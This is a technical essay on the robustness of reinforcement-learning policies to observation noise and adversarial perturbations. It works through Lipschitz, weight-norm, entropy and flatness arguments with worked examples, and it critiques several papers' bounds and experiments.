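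In the state-adversarial setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that a policy loses little reward if false observations barely change its action probabilities. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues then linked those probabilities to the norms of the weight matrices in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025).

### From weights to value

Let $L$ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the policy's mean network. If the observation error has length at most $\varepsilon$, the mean action moves by at most $L\varepsilon$. Pedley and colleagues compute $L$ as a product over the layers, using the smaller of the Frobenius norm and $\sqrt{\lVert W\rVert_1\lVert W\rVert_\infty}$ for each layer. Both are at least as large as the spectral norm, and setting a weight to zero cannot increase either one.

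The next step turns a shift in the mean into a change in the whole action distribution. The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\sup_E\,|P(E)-Q(E)| .$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. At a distance of 0.1, no set of actions is more than ten percentage points likelier under one distribution than under the other. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed covariance matrix $\Sigma$,

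$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)\le c\,\lVert\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\rVert_2,\qquad c=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance. If the components of the action are independent, this is the smallest of their variances. With unit variance, $c$ is 0.399. A shift of 1 in the mean then gives a bound of 0.399, close to the true distance of 0.383. A shift of 5 gives a bound of 1.99, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1.

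For policies that choose among discrete actions, Pedley and colleagues give $c=1/4$, measuring the change in the scores by its Euclidean length. This constant is too small. If the scores of two actions move from (0, 0) to (0.1, −0.1), the total variation is 0.050, but the formula gives at most 0.035. The constant $\sqrt2/4$, about 0.354, works for any number of actions.

The last step goes from action probabilities to reward. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected discounted reward from state $s$ when the policy observes the true states, and $\tilde V^\pi(s)$ the same quantity under the most damaging adversary. Zhang and colleagues' theorem states that

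$$\max_s\big\{V^\pi(s)-\tilde V^\pi(s)\big\}\le\alpha\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward in one step. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ enters twice, once for the number of steps at which the adversary can interfere and once for the reward at stake after each wrong action. With $\gamma=0.99$, each factor is 100. Putting the steps together gives

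$$V^\pi(s)-\tilde V^\pi(s)\;\le\;\alpha\,c\,L\,\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every state } s.$$

| Constant | What it measures | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| α | reward lost per unit of total variation | 19,802 × R_max at discount 0.99 |
| c | total variation per unit of movement in the mean action | 0.399 at unit action variance |
| L | largest movement of the mean action per unit of observation error | computed from the weights |
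| ε | largest length of the observation error | set by the sensor or the attacker |

### When the bound is informative

With a discount of 0.99, the total discounted reward always lies between $-100R_{\max}$ and $100R_{\max}$, so no adversary can reduce it by more than $200R_{\max}$. The bound is about $7{,}900\,L\varepsilon R_{\max}$, which is smaller than $200R_{\max}$ only when $L\varepsilon$ is below about 0.025.

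For an observation error of length 0.1, $L$ must be below 0.25. Guaranteeing that the policy loses at most a tenth of the possible range requires $L$ below 0.025, and such a policy barely responds to its observations. Three random 64 × 64 matrices at a common initial scale already have a spectral product of about 8, more than thirty times the limit of 0.25. The limit is looser for shorter horizons. With a discount of 0.9, $\alpha$ falls to 182 × $R_{\max}$, the largest possible loss is 20 × $R_{\max}$, and the threshold for $L\varepsilon$ rises to 0.28.

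The policies in Pedley and colleagues' experiments used a discount of 0.99 and an action standard deviation of 0.1. These values make $c$ ten times larger, 3.99, so $L\varepsilon$ has to be below 0.0025 for the bound to be informative. In their Hopper task, in which a one-legged robot learns to hop, the adversary could change every standardised reading by up to 0.075. Even if it changed only one reading, $L$ would have to be below 0.034. A policy that can make a robot hop is very unlikely to satisfy that, so any evidence that these policies are robust has to come from tests rather than from the bound.

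Since $c$ depends on the action variance, a designer can also lower the bound without changing the mean network's weights. Raising the action's standard deviation from 0.1 to 1 divides the bound by ten. But the extra randomness may reduce the reward when there is no adversary, and the bound does not include that loss.

The same chain applies to random sensor noise if the errors are independent from step to step. Gaussian errors have no maximum length, but their average length can replace $\varepsilon$ because the action distribution under noise is an average over the possible false observations. With three readings and a standard deviation of 0.1 on each, the average length is 0.16, and the bound is informative only for $L$ below about 0.16.

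Is $\alpha$ so large only because the proof is crude? A small example suggests not. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while it stands and −1 per step for ever once it falls, starting with the step of the fall. On correct observations it never falls, but false ones give it a probability $\delta$ of the fatal action at every step. With a discount of 0.99 it loses

$$\frac{200\,\delta}{0.01+0.99\,\delta}.$$

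For $\delta=0.001$ the loss is 18.2 and the bound is 19.8. The theorem has to cover environments like this one, where a tiny probability of error recurs at every step and no error can be undone. Most tasks are more forgiving, but the theorem does not use that fact. (For $\delta$ below 0.0001 the loss even exceeds the stated bound, by up to 1%. The slightly larger constant $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 20,000 × $R_{\max}$ here, is safe, and the threshold of 0.025 stays the same.)

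The theorem also limits only how much the adversary can change a policy's value. In Zhang and colleagues' three-state environment, an attack reduces the optimal policy's value from 100 to 0 and leaves the random policy's value at 50. A policy that always takes the first action is also unaffected, and its value is 0 from one starting state and 100 from the other two. All policies that ignore their observations have a bound of zero, whether they perform well or badly.

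### Averages and local sensitivity

The worst state can dominate a bound even if the policy almost never visits it. Pedley and colleagues therefore prove a second version, for the expected loss from a given distribution of starting states. It replaces the largest total variation with an average:

$$J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi)\le\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\Big[\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)\Big].$$

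Here $J$ is the expected value without the adversary, $\tilde J$ is the expected value with it, and $d^\pi$ is the discounted distribution of states that the policy visits without it. We can therefore estimate the average from runs without the adversary, but finding the worst false observation at each state still requires a search.

Suppose false observations can change the action distribution by 0.5 in 1% of the visited states and not at all in the others. The bound based on the worst state is 9,901 × $R_{\max}$, far above the maximum possible loss of 200 × $R_{\max}$. The bound based on the average change, 0.005, is 99 × $R_{\max}$. This improvement disappears if we replace the average with $cL\varepsilon$, as Pedley and colleagues do to obtain a bound from the weights alone, because $L$ covers every possible observation.

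A local version keeps some of the information by replacing $L$ with the norm of the network's Jacobian at the current state and adding a correction for how quickly the Jacobian changes nearby. This suits tanh networks, whose slopes change gradually, but not ReLU networks, whose slopes jump. For example, a ReLU with an input of −0.01 has a slope of zero, but an error of 0.1 can still activate it.

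### When a more sensitive policy is safer

Consider a system with one number as its state, which should stay at zero:

$$x' = 1.2x+u,\qquad u=-k\,(x+w).$$

Without control, the state grows by 20% per step. The policy observes the state with an independent error $w$ and applies an opposing action proportional to the observed value. Its Lipschitz constant is exactly $k$, so the example does not depend on how loosely the norm product bounds that constant.

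Substituting the policy into the system gives $x'=(1.2-k)x-kw$. The state settles only if $1.2-k$ lies between −1 and 1, so $k$ must lie between 0.2 and 2.2. The variance of the state then converges to

$$\frac{k^2}{1-(1.2-k)^2}$$

times the variance of the noise.

| k | Factor on the state per step | Steady-state variance ÷ noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | none, the state grows without limit |
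| 0.21 | 0.99 | 2.2 |
| 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 2.1 | −0.9 | 23.2 |

Reducing $k$ from 1.2 to 0.37 makes the system less vulnerable to noise, as expected from the Lipschitz argument. Reducing it further to 0.21 makes the variance five times larger. At $k=0.21$ each error moves the action less, but the policy corrects so weakly that the effects of old errors persist and add up. An offset takes 69 steps to halve, compared with about four at $k=0.37$.

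If the system grows by a factor $a>1$ per step, stability requires $k$ above $a-1$. The gain with the lowest variance is $(a^2-1)/a$, which gives a variance $a^2-1$ times that of the noise. A more unstable system therefore needs a more sensitive policy and is more exposed to noise even with the best gain. If a training method keeps the policy's Lipschitz constant below $a-1$, no policy it produces can stabilise the system. For a system that is stable on its own, such as $x'=0.8x+u$, the variance falls to zero as $k$ does. The same change in a policy's sensitivity can therefore help in one task and do harm in another.

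In some tasks, the best policy also switches sharply between actions. The fastest way to move a cart to a target and stop there is full acceleration followed by full braking, so the ideal policy jumps between the two and has no finite Lipschitz constant. A vehicle heading straight for a pillar likewise has to go left or right. Suppose its steering ranges from −1 to 1, and a smooth policy moves between these extremes with a slope of 10. In a band 0.1 wide around the centre line, the vehicle then steers at less than half strength and may hit the pillar. A policy with a jump at the centre line avoids this. A small sensor error may flip its choice, but both routes are good, so the large change of action reduces the reward very little, provided the vehicle soon leaves the region where noise can flip the choice again.

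### Guarantees for Lipschitz feedback policies

A guarantee for a whole control loop requires some evidence that the policy controls the system well. In *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021) get this evidence from an expert. The learner fits a policy to states and the expert's actions, with the policy's Lipschitz constant constrained to be at most a chosen limit $L$. The expert must be optimal for a smooth, strongly convex cost, and the system's response to states and actions must be Lipschitz. The paper also assumes a bound on how fast the expert's future cost can grow with distance from the target.

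Their stability argument tracks how far the learned policy's action can be from the expert's. Measurement errors of length at most $\zeta$ contribute up to $L\zeta$, and imperfect imitation contributes up to $\eta$, the largest gap between the two policies within a ball of radius $r$ around the target. If the expert shrinks the state by at least a factor $q<1$ per step, and an action error of 1 moves the next state by at most $\ell$, then

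$$\lVert x_{t+1}\rVert\le q\,\lVert x_t\rVert+\ell\,(L\zeta+\eta).$$

The state stays inside the ball as long as

$$L\zeta+\eta\le\frac{(1-q)\,r}{\ell},$$

and it eventually comes within about $\ell(L\zeta+\eta)/(1-q)$ of the target. The term $\eta$ excludes policies that are smooth but useless. Take the scalar system above with an expert gain of 0.37, so that $q=0.83$, and let $\ell$ and $r$ be 1. The right-hand side is then 0.17. A learned gain of 0.21 differs from the expert by up to 0.16, which leaves room only for measurement errors up to 0.048. A gain of 0.15 differs by 0.22 and fails the condition, and with that gain the system is in fact unstable.

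Tightening the Lipschitz limit $L$ can raise or lower $\eta$. If $L$ is below the expert's own constant $L^*$, the learner can't match the demonstrations, which raises $\eta$. But a smaller $L$ also limits how much the two policies can differ between demonstrations. At a distance $d$ from the nearest demonstrated state, the guarantee allows a gap of $(L+L^*)d$ plus the training error, and the first term shrinks as $L$ does.

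Al Makdah and colleagues also bound the extra cost due to measurement errors. For small errors, the leading term of this bound contains $L^2\sqrt{1+L^2}$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, so doubling a large $L$ raises the bound about eightfold. They nonetheless describe the bound as linear in $L$. It holds under the same condition of closeness to the expert.

One test used a simulated vehicle and a linear expert with a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. With a Lipschitz limit of 1, the learner reproduced the expert exactly. With a limit of 0.1, it followed the reference path less well, but measurement errors of length up to 0.5 hardly changed its performance. The results showed the same pattern for a wheeled robot, with an expert constant of 16.65 and limits of 50 and 0.5. The paper concludes that nominal performance can improve only if robustness decreases.

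That conclusion is too general. In the scalar system, raising $k$ from 0.21 to 0.37 speeds up correction and improves resistance to noise. Neither of their test systems could have shown this, because neither runs away when the controller does nothing. The wheeled robot stays still, and the vehicle at most keeps its current velocity. Zhang and colleagues also report that their more robust policies performed noticeably better in several environments even without an adversary.

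*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* continues this line of work but drops the requirement that the policy be close to an optimal expert. It extends Zhang and colleagues' theorem to deterministic policies, where total variation is no help, because two different deterministic actions always have a distance of 1, however close they are. It measures the distance between the actions themselves. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the loss of value is at most

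$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(L_r+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}L_P\Big)L\,\varepsilon .$$

The constant $L_r$ limits how fast the reward changes with the state and action, and $L_P$ limits how fast the distribution of the next state changes, in total variation. A system without random disturbances has no finite $L_P$, because any change of action that alters the next state produces a total variation of 1. The simulated walking robots on which the paper tests its deterministic policies have deterministic physics, so the bound does not apply to them. Adding a little randomness to the dynamics makes $L_P$ finite but large. If the next state moves one for one with the action and has a random disturbance with standard deviation 0.01, $L_P$ is at least 40. With a discount of 0.99, the action may then change by no more than about 0.00025 before the bound exceeds the largest possible loss.

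The paper's bound for discrete actions has a different weakness. It limits the total variation to $m^2/2$ times the network's Lipschitz bound times the error, where $m$ is the number of actions. For a CartPole policy with two actions, a network bound of 10 and errors up to 0.1, this gives 2, but total variation can't exceed 1. If the change in the scores is measured by its largest entry, $m^2/2$ can be replaced with 1/2 for any $m$, which lowers the bound to 0.5. Even with the smaller constant, the loss bound at a discount of 0.99 is 5,000 × $R_{\max}$, while the policy can't lose more than 100 × $R_{\max}$.

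An imitator also loses reward by copying the expert imperfectly. The paper adds this loss to the robustness certificate to get the worst-case difference in reward between the expert and the attacked imitator. Limiting sensitivity too tightly can therefore reduce the certificate but increase the total, because the imitator copies the expert less accurately.

### What a norm can prove

All of these results are one-way implications. If the rewards are bounded, the action variance is fixed and $\alpha cL\varepsilon$ is small, then no observation error within the budget can reduce the policy's reward by much. One can check this from the weights without running the policy.

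A large norm product does not prove that a policy is fragile. The product may far exceed the policy's true sensitivity, or the changed actions may have little effect on reward. Even a large sensitivity found by direct search proves only that the action can change a lot. Proving fragility requires finding observation errors that lower the policy's reward. When the bounds for two policies both exceed the largest possible loss, as they do for most trained networks, the theory also does not predict which policy is more robust. Whether norms correlate with robustness among such policies has to be tested empirically.

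## Comparing trained policies: weight norms, entropy and observation noise

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues tested whether norms track robustness by training 50 policies on each of two chaotic systems, computing the policies' norms and adding noise to their observations. Groups of policies with smaller norm products tended to lose less performance under noise. But the groups were trained with different entropy coefficients, which may have affected norms and robustness separately.

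### Two chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, tiny differences between two states grow quickly, so small control errors can have large effects later. Hosseinkhan-Boucher (2025), in *On Learning-Based Control of Dynamical Systems*, a thesis that repeats the study as one of its chapters, describes both systems in detail. The Lorenz system, a very simplified model of weather, has only three numbers as its state. With a control input $u_i$ added to each equation, it is

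$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot x_1 &= 10\,(x_2-x_1)+u_1,\\
\dot x_2 &= x_1(28-x_3)-x_2+u_2,\\
\dot x_3 &= x_1x_2-\tfrac{8}{3}x_3+u_3 .
\end{aligned}
$$

Without control, the state circles one of two points and switches between them at irregular times. These points, (8.49, 8.49, 27) and (−8.49, −8.49, 27), are unstable equilibria. A state exactly on one would stay there, but any small deviation grows. The policy observes all three coordinates of the state and sets all three control inputs.

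The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation describes, among other things, the stability of flame fronts. Its state is a whole curve $x(z)$ on a loop of length 22:

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial t}=-x\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial z}-\frac{\partial^2 x}{\partial z^2}-\frac{\partial^4 x}{\partial z^4}+\text{control}.$$

The second-derivative term amplifies waves and the fourth-derivative term damps them, especially short ones. A small wave $\sin(qz)$ grows at the rate $q^2-q^4$. On this loop, waves with one, two or three crests grow and shorter ones die out, while the first term on the right transfers energy between them. The simulation stores the curve as 64 numbers. Even without noise, the policy has incomplete information about the state, because it receives eight readings, each an average of the curve near one sensor. It controls eight actuators that push the curve up or down at fixed places.

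### How entropy enters the training

For each system, Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues trained ten PPO policies, with different random seeds, at each of five entropy coefficients, one of them zero. The policies minimise

$$J_m=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h}\gamma^h c(X_h,U_h)\Big]-\alpha_m\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h}\gamma^h\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid X_h)\big)\Big],$$

where $c$ is the cost of a step, $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the action distribution and $\alpha_m$ is the coefficient at training step $m$. The paper prints a plus sign before the entropy term. In a minimisation, a plus would penalise random actions, the opposite of what the paper describes, and the thesis has the minus sign.

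The coefficient fell linearly to zero over the first quarter of training. After that, all the policies minimised only the cost. Any differences between the final groups must therefore be lasting effects of the early phase.

The form of the policy makes these effects indirect. For a Gaussian policy whose variances $v_j$ do not depend on the observation, the entropy is

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac12\sum_j\log(2\pi e\,v_j),$$

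which doesn't contain the weights of the mean network at all. Doubling the standard deviation of one action component adds 0.69 to the entropy, whatever the mean network computes. The bonus thus has no gradient with respect to these weights and can't shrink them directly. It widens the action distribution, and the mean network then learns from noisier experience. If that leads to smaller weights, the cause is the way the noise changes learning, and the paper does not isolate this mechanism.

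No policy received noisy observations during training. For the tests, Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues added Gaussian noise at three intensities and started runs near each non-zero equilibrium, two for Lorenz and three for Kuramoto-Sivashinsky. They measured robustness by the rate of excess risk, which is the proportional increase in cost caused by the noise.

### The results

Noise raised the cost on both systems, and more noise generally raised it further. The effect of the entropy coefficient depended on the system.

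| | Lorenz | Kuramoto-Sivashinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Readings the policy receives | 3 | 8 |
| Control inputs | 3 | 8 |
| Training interactions | 1 million | 2 million |
| Interactions before the coefficient reaches zero | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| Norm product as the coefficient rises | tends to fall | falls, then rises at the highest coefficient |
| Rate of excess risk as the coefficient rises | tends to fall | falls, then rises at the highest coefficient |

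The norm product followed a similar pattern for the operator norms with $p=1$, $2$ and $\infty$ and for the Frobenius norm. The groups were easiest to tell apart with $p=2$ and the Frobenius norm, perhaps because a single large column determines the $p=1$ norm and a single large row determines the $p=\infty$ norm. Norms also varied less among policies trained with some entropy than among those trained without it, especially on Kuramoto-Sivashinsky, although the highest entropy coefficient was an exception there. The paper reports similar observations for the total parameter norm but shows no data.

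The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky result is stronger than the Lorenz result because both quantities change direction at the same end of the coefficient's range. A norm that only fell as the coefficient rose would have given the wrong prediction there. On Lorenz, both quantities drift downwards as the coefficient rises, which many unrelated quantities could also do.

In both systems, groups with lower norms were generally more robust. These group trends don't show the effect in the previous section's scalar example, where reducing a policy's sensitivity too far made noise more harmful. Training may never have produced policies with responses weak enough for that effect to appear.

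### From groups to single policies

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues conclude that the norm measures are correlated with robustness, but they report no correlation coefficient. They plot norms and excess risk separately against the entropy coefficient, never against each other. In the slides for his thesis defence, *On Learning-based Control of Dynamical Systems*, Hosseinkhan-Boucher (2025) describes the two as having a "similar trend", which is closer to what the plots can support. The thesis chapter adds no correlation analysis either.

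Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, in this case the rankings of policies by norm and by excess risk. A pair of policies agrees if the one with the higher norm also has the higher excess risk. Tau is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely, 0 if agreements and disagreements balance, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

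Here are invented data for eight policies, four trained with a high entropy coefficient and four with a low one.

| Group | Norm product | Excess risk | Tau within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High entropy | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0 |
| Low entropy | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 5, 7 | 0 |

Within each group of four policies, three pairs agree and three disagree, so the norm gives no information about which policy is more robust. If we pool all eight policies, the 16 pairs that combine one policy from each group all agree. That makes 22 agreements and 6 disagreements, so tau is 16/28, or 0.57. The correlation comes entirely from the difference between the groups.

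The effect could be larger with five groups of ten, as in the study. Of the 1,225 pairs of 50 policies, 1,000 combine policies from different groups. If the groups were perfectly separated in both norm and risk, but the two were unrelated within each group, tau would be 0.82. Even if a higher norm always went with a lower risk within each group, the pooled tau would still be 0.63.

The group averages also provide few comparisons. Two unrelated rankings of five items have a 1 in 120 chance of agreeing completely and a 1 in 24 chance of disagreeing on at most one pair. Agreement this close is some evidence of an association, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the entropy coefficient affects both rankings.

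The entropy coefficient could affect both weight norms and robustness in several ways. Noisier actions early in training take the system to more varied states, and practice in recovering from them may help a policy recover from false readings. The same noise may separately lead to smaller weights. Large training updates could also increase the weights and leave a worse policy. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues measured how much the action distribution changed from one update to the next. On Lorenz, the changes were largest at the two lowest coefficients. On Kuramoto-Sivashinsky, they were largest at zero and at the highest coefficient, the same groups that did worse on robustness.

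A third possibility is that the low-norm policies control the system less forcefully. A weak policy has small weights and reacts little to noise, but its cost without noise may be high. Dividing by that high cost lowers its rate of excess risk, so the policy can look more robust than one that controls the system better. The paper plots only the rates, so we can't rule this out.

Computing tau within each group of ten trained policies and averaging the results could answer part of the question without new training runs. For unrelated quantities, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.25 in a group of ten and about 0.11 when averaged over five groups, so a true within-group value of 0.3 would probably be detectable. The policies trained without entropy on Kuramoto-Sivashinsky would be especially useful, since their norms vary widely while their training settings are identical. An experiment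 that changes the norms directly, with the entropy coefficient fixed, could test for causation.

The study was also limited to one training algorithm and independent Gaussian noise on two simulated systems. It did not test adversarial perturbations, and some evidence on unseen environments suggests the opposite of what it found.

### Does the product include the output layer?

The Lipschitz explanation requires the product to include every weight matrix between the observation and the mean action. The paper gives the mean network's depth as 2 and multiplies the norms of two layers. But the authors used the default settings of Stable-Baselines3, a reinforcement learning library, which give a PPO policy three such matrices, one for each of the two hidden layers of 64 units and one for the output layer.

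The thesis gives the same depth and width and does not mention the output layer in its definition of the product. The defence slides call the measure a Lipschitz upper bound, which is correct only if the product includes the output layer. The product may have included all three matrices, with the stated depth counting only hidden layers, or the experiments may have used a modified version of the default network, but the published descriptions don't make this clear.

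If the product of spectral norms leaves out the output layer, the error could be large. Suppose two policies have the same hidden layers, with spectral norms of 2 and 3, but output layers with norms of 0.5 and 5. Without the output layer, both products are 6, while the true upper bounds are 3 and 30. Stable-Baselines3 also initialises the output layer at a much smaller scale than the hidden layers. At the start of training, each hidden layer has a spectral norm of 1.41 and the output layer has one of 0.01, so the product is 2 without the output layer and 0.02 with it. Much of the growth in a policy's sensitivity may therefore take place in the output layer.

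A partial product could still correlate with robustness if the norms of the hidden and output layers tend to grow together, but the proof of the Lipschitz bound would no longer support that correlation.

### Does entropy itself bring robustness?

There is a theoretical reason to expect entropy regularisation to help, and it doesn't involve weight norms. Consider a single decision among $n$ actions. An adversary may subtract an amount $\Delta(a)$ from the reward $r(a)$ of each action, but it has to pay for this by raising other rewards. The following identity holds for any policy $\pi$ and coefficient $\alpha>0$:

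$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+\alpha\mathcal{H}(\pi)-\alpha\log n=\min_\Delta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(a)-\Delta(a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)/\alpha}\le 1 .$$

The right-hand side is the reward that the policy is guaranteed to get whatever the adversary does. Maximising reward plus entropy maximises this guaranteed reward, because the term $\alpha\log n$ is constant.

Suppose two actions have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and $\alpha=1$. A policy that always takes the first action normally earns 1.0, but the adversary can subtract up to 0.69 from that action's reward by greatly raising the other's, so the policy is guaranteed only 0.31. A policy that chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin normally earns 0.95 and is also guaranteed 0.95, because the adversary can lower one action's reward only by raising the other's by at least as much.

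Eysenbach and Levine (2022), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, apply this type of argument to sequences of decisions. They prove that maximum-entropy training maximises a lower bound on performance under certain disturbances to the rewards and dynamics, but note that it isn't necessarily the best method for robustness. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) extends the result on rewards to a broader class of regularisers.

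The earlier paper *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows how to construct, for any set of possible reward functions, a single reward for which maximum-entropy training produces a policy that is robust over the whole set. This reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so one has to solve the robust problem before constructing it, which limits the theorem's use in practice.

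These theorems don't explain the results on the two chaotic systems. They apply to false rewards and changed dynamics, but the experiment added noise to observations. They also apply to a policy that is optimal for the objective with entropy, but the experiment removed the entropy term for the last three quarters of training. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues suggest that the result might extend to incomplete observations if the state is redefined as a probability distribution over the true states. However, their policies respond only to the latest observation and don't compute such a distribution.

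Soft actor-critic (SAC), another maximum-entropy algorithm, keeps an entropy bonus throughout training. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) compares SAC with three variants that reward simpler behaviour. MIRACLE favours actions close to a learned typical distribution. SPAC favours actions that a sequence model can predict from earlier ones, and LZ-SAC favours action sequences that a standard compression program can shorten. After training, Saanum and colleagues added Gaussian noise, at scales from 0.01 to 0.5, to the observations in seven simulated control tasks.

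Under noise, SAC's average return fell to 30% of its noise-free level and LZ-SAC's to 28%. MIRACLE and SPAC earned less without noise but lost a smaller percentage of their return under it. LZ-SAC still earned the highest return at every noise level, so it was the most robust by absolute return but among the least robust by proportional loss. Measured by a rate like the one Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues used, it would have ranked below policies that earned less in every condition.

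An entropy bonus evidently does not guarantee robustness to observation noise, though the comparison does not show that the bonus is useless, because it included no version of SAC without it. Saanum and colleagues halved the bonus, which often lowered returns, but they report this only for learning without noise. They did not measure weight norms. Their explanation is that an observation error matters less when a policy's actions vary less with the state. The Lipschitz argument starts from the same idea, but here the low sensitivity came from a preference for simple actions rather than a limit on weights.

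### The Fisher information as a rival measure

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues also tested a measure that uses the states a policy visits as well as its weights. The Fisher information describes how strongly the action distribution responds to small changes in the parameters. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, gives a single number. For a Gaussian policy, the log-probability of action $u$ in state $x$ is, apart from terms that don't involve the mean network,

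$$\log\pi(u\mid x)=-\sum_j\frac{(u_j-\mu_j(x))^2}{2v_j}.$$

Differentiate this twice with respect to the parameters, reverse the sign and average over the actions. The terms with second derivatives of $\mu_j$ disappear, since the average of $u_j$ is $\mu_j(x)$, and the trace is

$$\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathcal{I}(x)=\sum_j\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\theta_\mu}\mu_j(x)\rVert_2^2}{v_j}.$$

The trace is thus the mean squared gradient of the action with respect to the parameters, divided by the variance of the action. A more random policy automatically gets a lower score. Doubling the standard deviation of the actions divides the trace by four, even if the mean network and its response to observation errors stay the same.

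This is a problem for a study that varies entropy. If some of the extra action variance remains through the later part of training, that alone will lower the trace for high-entropy groups. The paper does not report the final variances. Multiplying each squared gradient by the corresponding action variance would remove the effect.

With that correction, the trace has a real connection to observation noise. Take a policy with one action, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of its mean with respect to the biases of the first layer. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the observation is $W_1^{\top}\delta$. Since $\delta$ is part of the full parameter gradient,

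$$\lVert\nabla_x\mu(x)\rVert_2\le\lVert W_1\rVert_2\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\lVert W_1\rVert_2\sqrt{v\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathcal{I}(x)} .$$

A low trace, a low action variance and a small first layer together imply that the policy is insensitive near $x$. Unlike the norm product, this bound is local, so one can evaluate it in the states the policy visits, and it accounts for saturated units there.

Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues plotted the distribution of the trace over visited states for three of the five coefficients: zero, an intermediate value and the highest. All the distributions had long tails of high values, so each policy was much more sensitive to its parameters in some states than in others. On Lorenz, the group with the highest coefficient was the most robust and had lower values than the others. On Kuramoto-Sivashinsky, the intermediate group was the most robust and had the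 most concentrated distribution, while the other two had heavier tails. The ordering matches that of the excess risk, but it is weaker evidence than the result for norms because the comparison covers three groups per system and does not correct for the variance effect.

The paper also proposes the trace of the Fisher information as a proxy for flatness, meaning how little the expected cost changes when the parameters change. The two are not equivalent, because only flatness depends on the cost. In an environment where every action costs the same, the expected cost is perfectly flat whatever the weights are, but the trace can be arbitrarily high. The paper therefore claims only that the two might be related.

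### Flat rewards

Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study flatness itself. They call a maximum of the expected reward $\mathcal{E}$-flat if changing the parameters by any vector of length up to $\mathcal{E}$ leaves the reward the same. They call a policy $\Delta$-action robust if adding errors of length up to $\Delta$ to its actions leaves the reward the same. Their proposition states that an $\mathcal{E}$-flat maximum is $\Delta^*$-action robust, with

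$$\Delta^*\le\lVert J\rVert\,\mathcal{E}+O(\mathcal{E}^2),$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the mean action with respect to the parameters. The idea is that a small change $\epsilon$ in the parameters shifts the action by about $J\epsilon$, so a policy that tolerates the parameter change should tolerate the shift in action as well.

The inequality gives an upper bound on the tolerated action error, but a guarantee needs a lower bound. Suppose a policy has two parameters and two action components, $\mu_1=10\theta_1$ and $\mu_2=0.1\theta_2$, and the reward is flat for parameter changes up to 0.1. These changes produce action errors of up to 1 in the first component but only up to 0.01 in the second. The norm of $J$ is 10, so the formula gives a bound of 1. An error of 0.5 in the second component is within that bound, but the flatness provides no evidence about its effect on the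 reward. A guarantee would have to use the smallest singular value of $J$ instead of the largest.

Another mismatch is that changing the weights shifts the actions in all states together, whereas action errors can be unrelated from one step to the next. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates the proposition with more explicit assumptions. It allows a small loss of reward instead of none, and it assumes that the derivative matrix has full row rank, so that for any small shift in the action, there is a parameter change that produces it. It keeps the same upper limit on $\Delta^*$.

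If a policy with Lipschitz constant $L$ tolerates any action errors up to $\Delta$, it also tolerates observation errors up to $\Delta/L$. For example, with $\Delta=0.2$ and $L=4$, it tolerates observation errors up to 0.05. Robustness to action errors provides information about reward that a weight norm does not, and two policies with the same norm can differ greatly in this robustness.

Lee and Yoon combined PPO with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to find flatter maxima. At each step, SAM moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that worsens performance, then uses the gradient computed there to update the original parameters. In a navigation task with a narrow gap between two obstacles, standard PPO took the shortest path through the gap, where a small action error could cause a collision. The policies trained with SAM kept a safer distance from the obstacles. Their advantage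 came from taking a safer route, which a policy can do without having smaller weights.

Lee and Yoon also report consistent benefits on three simulated walking robots when they changed the actions, dynamics or rewards, but they did not test noisy observations. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), which applies SAM to language models, summarises their finding as robustness to uncertainty in actions, states and rewards. However, the uncertainty about states came from the changed dynamics, and the policy still observed the true state.

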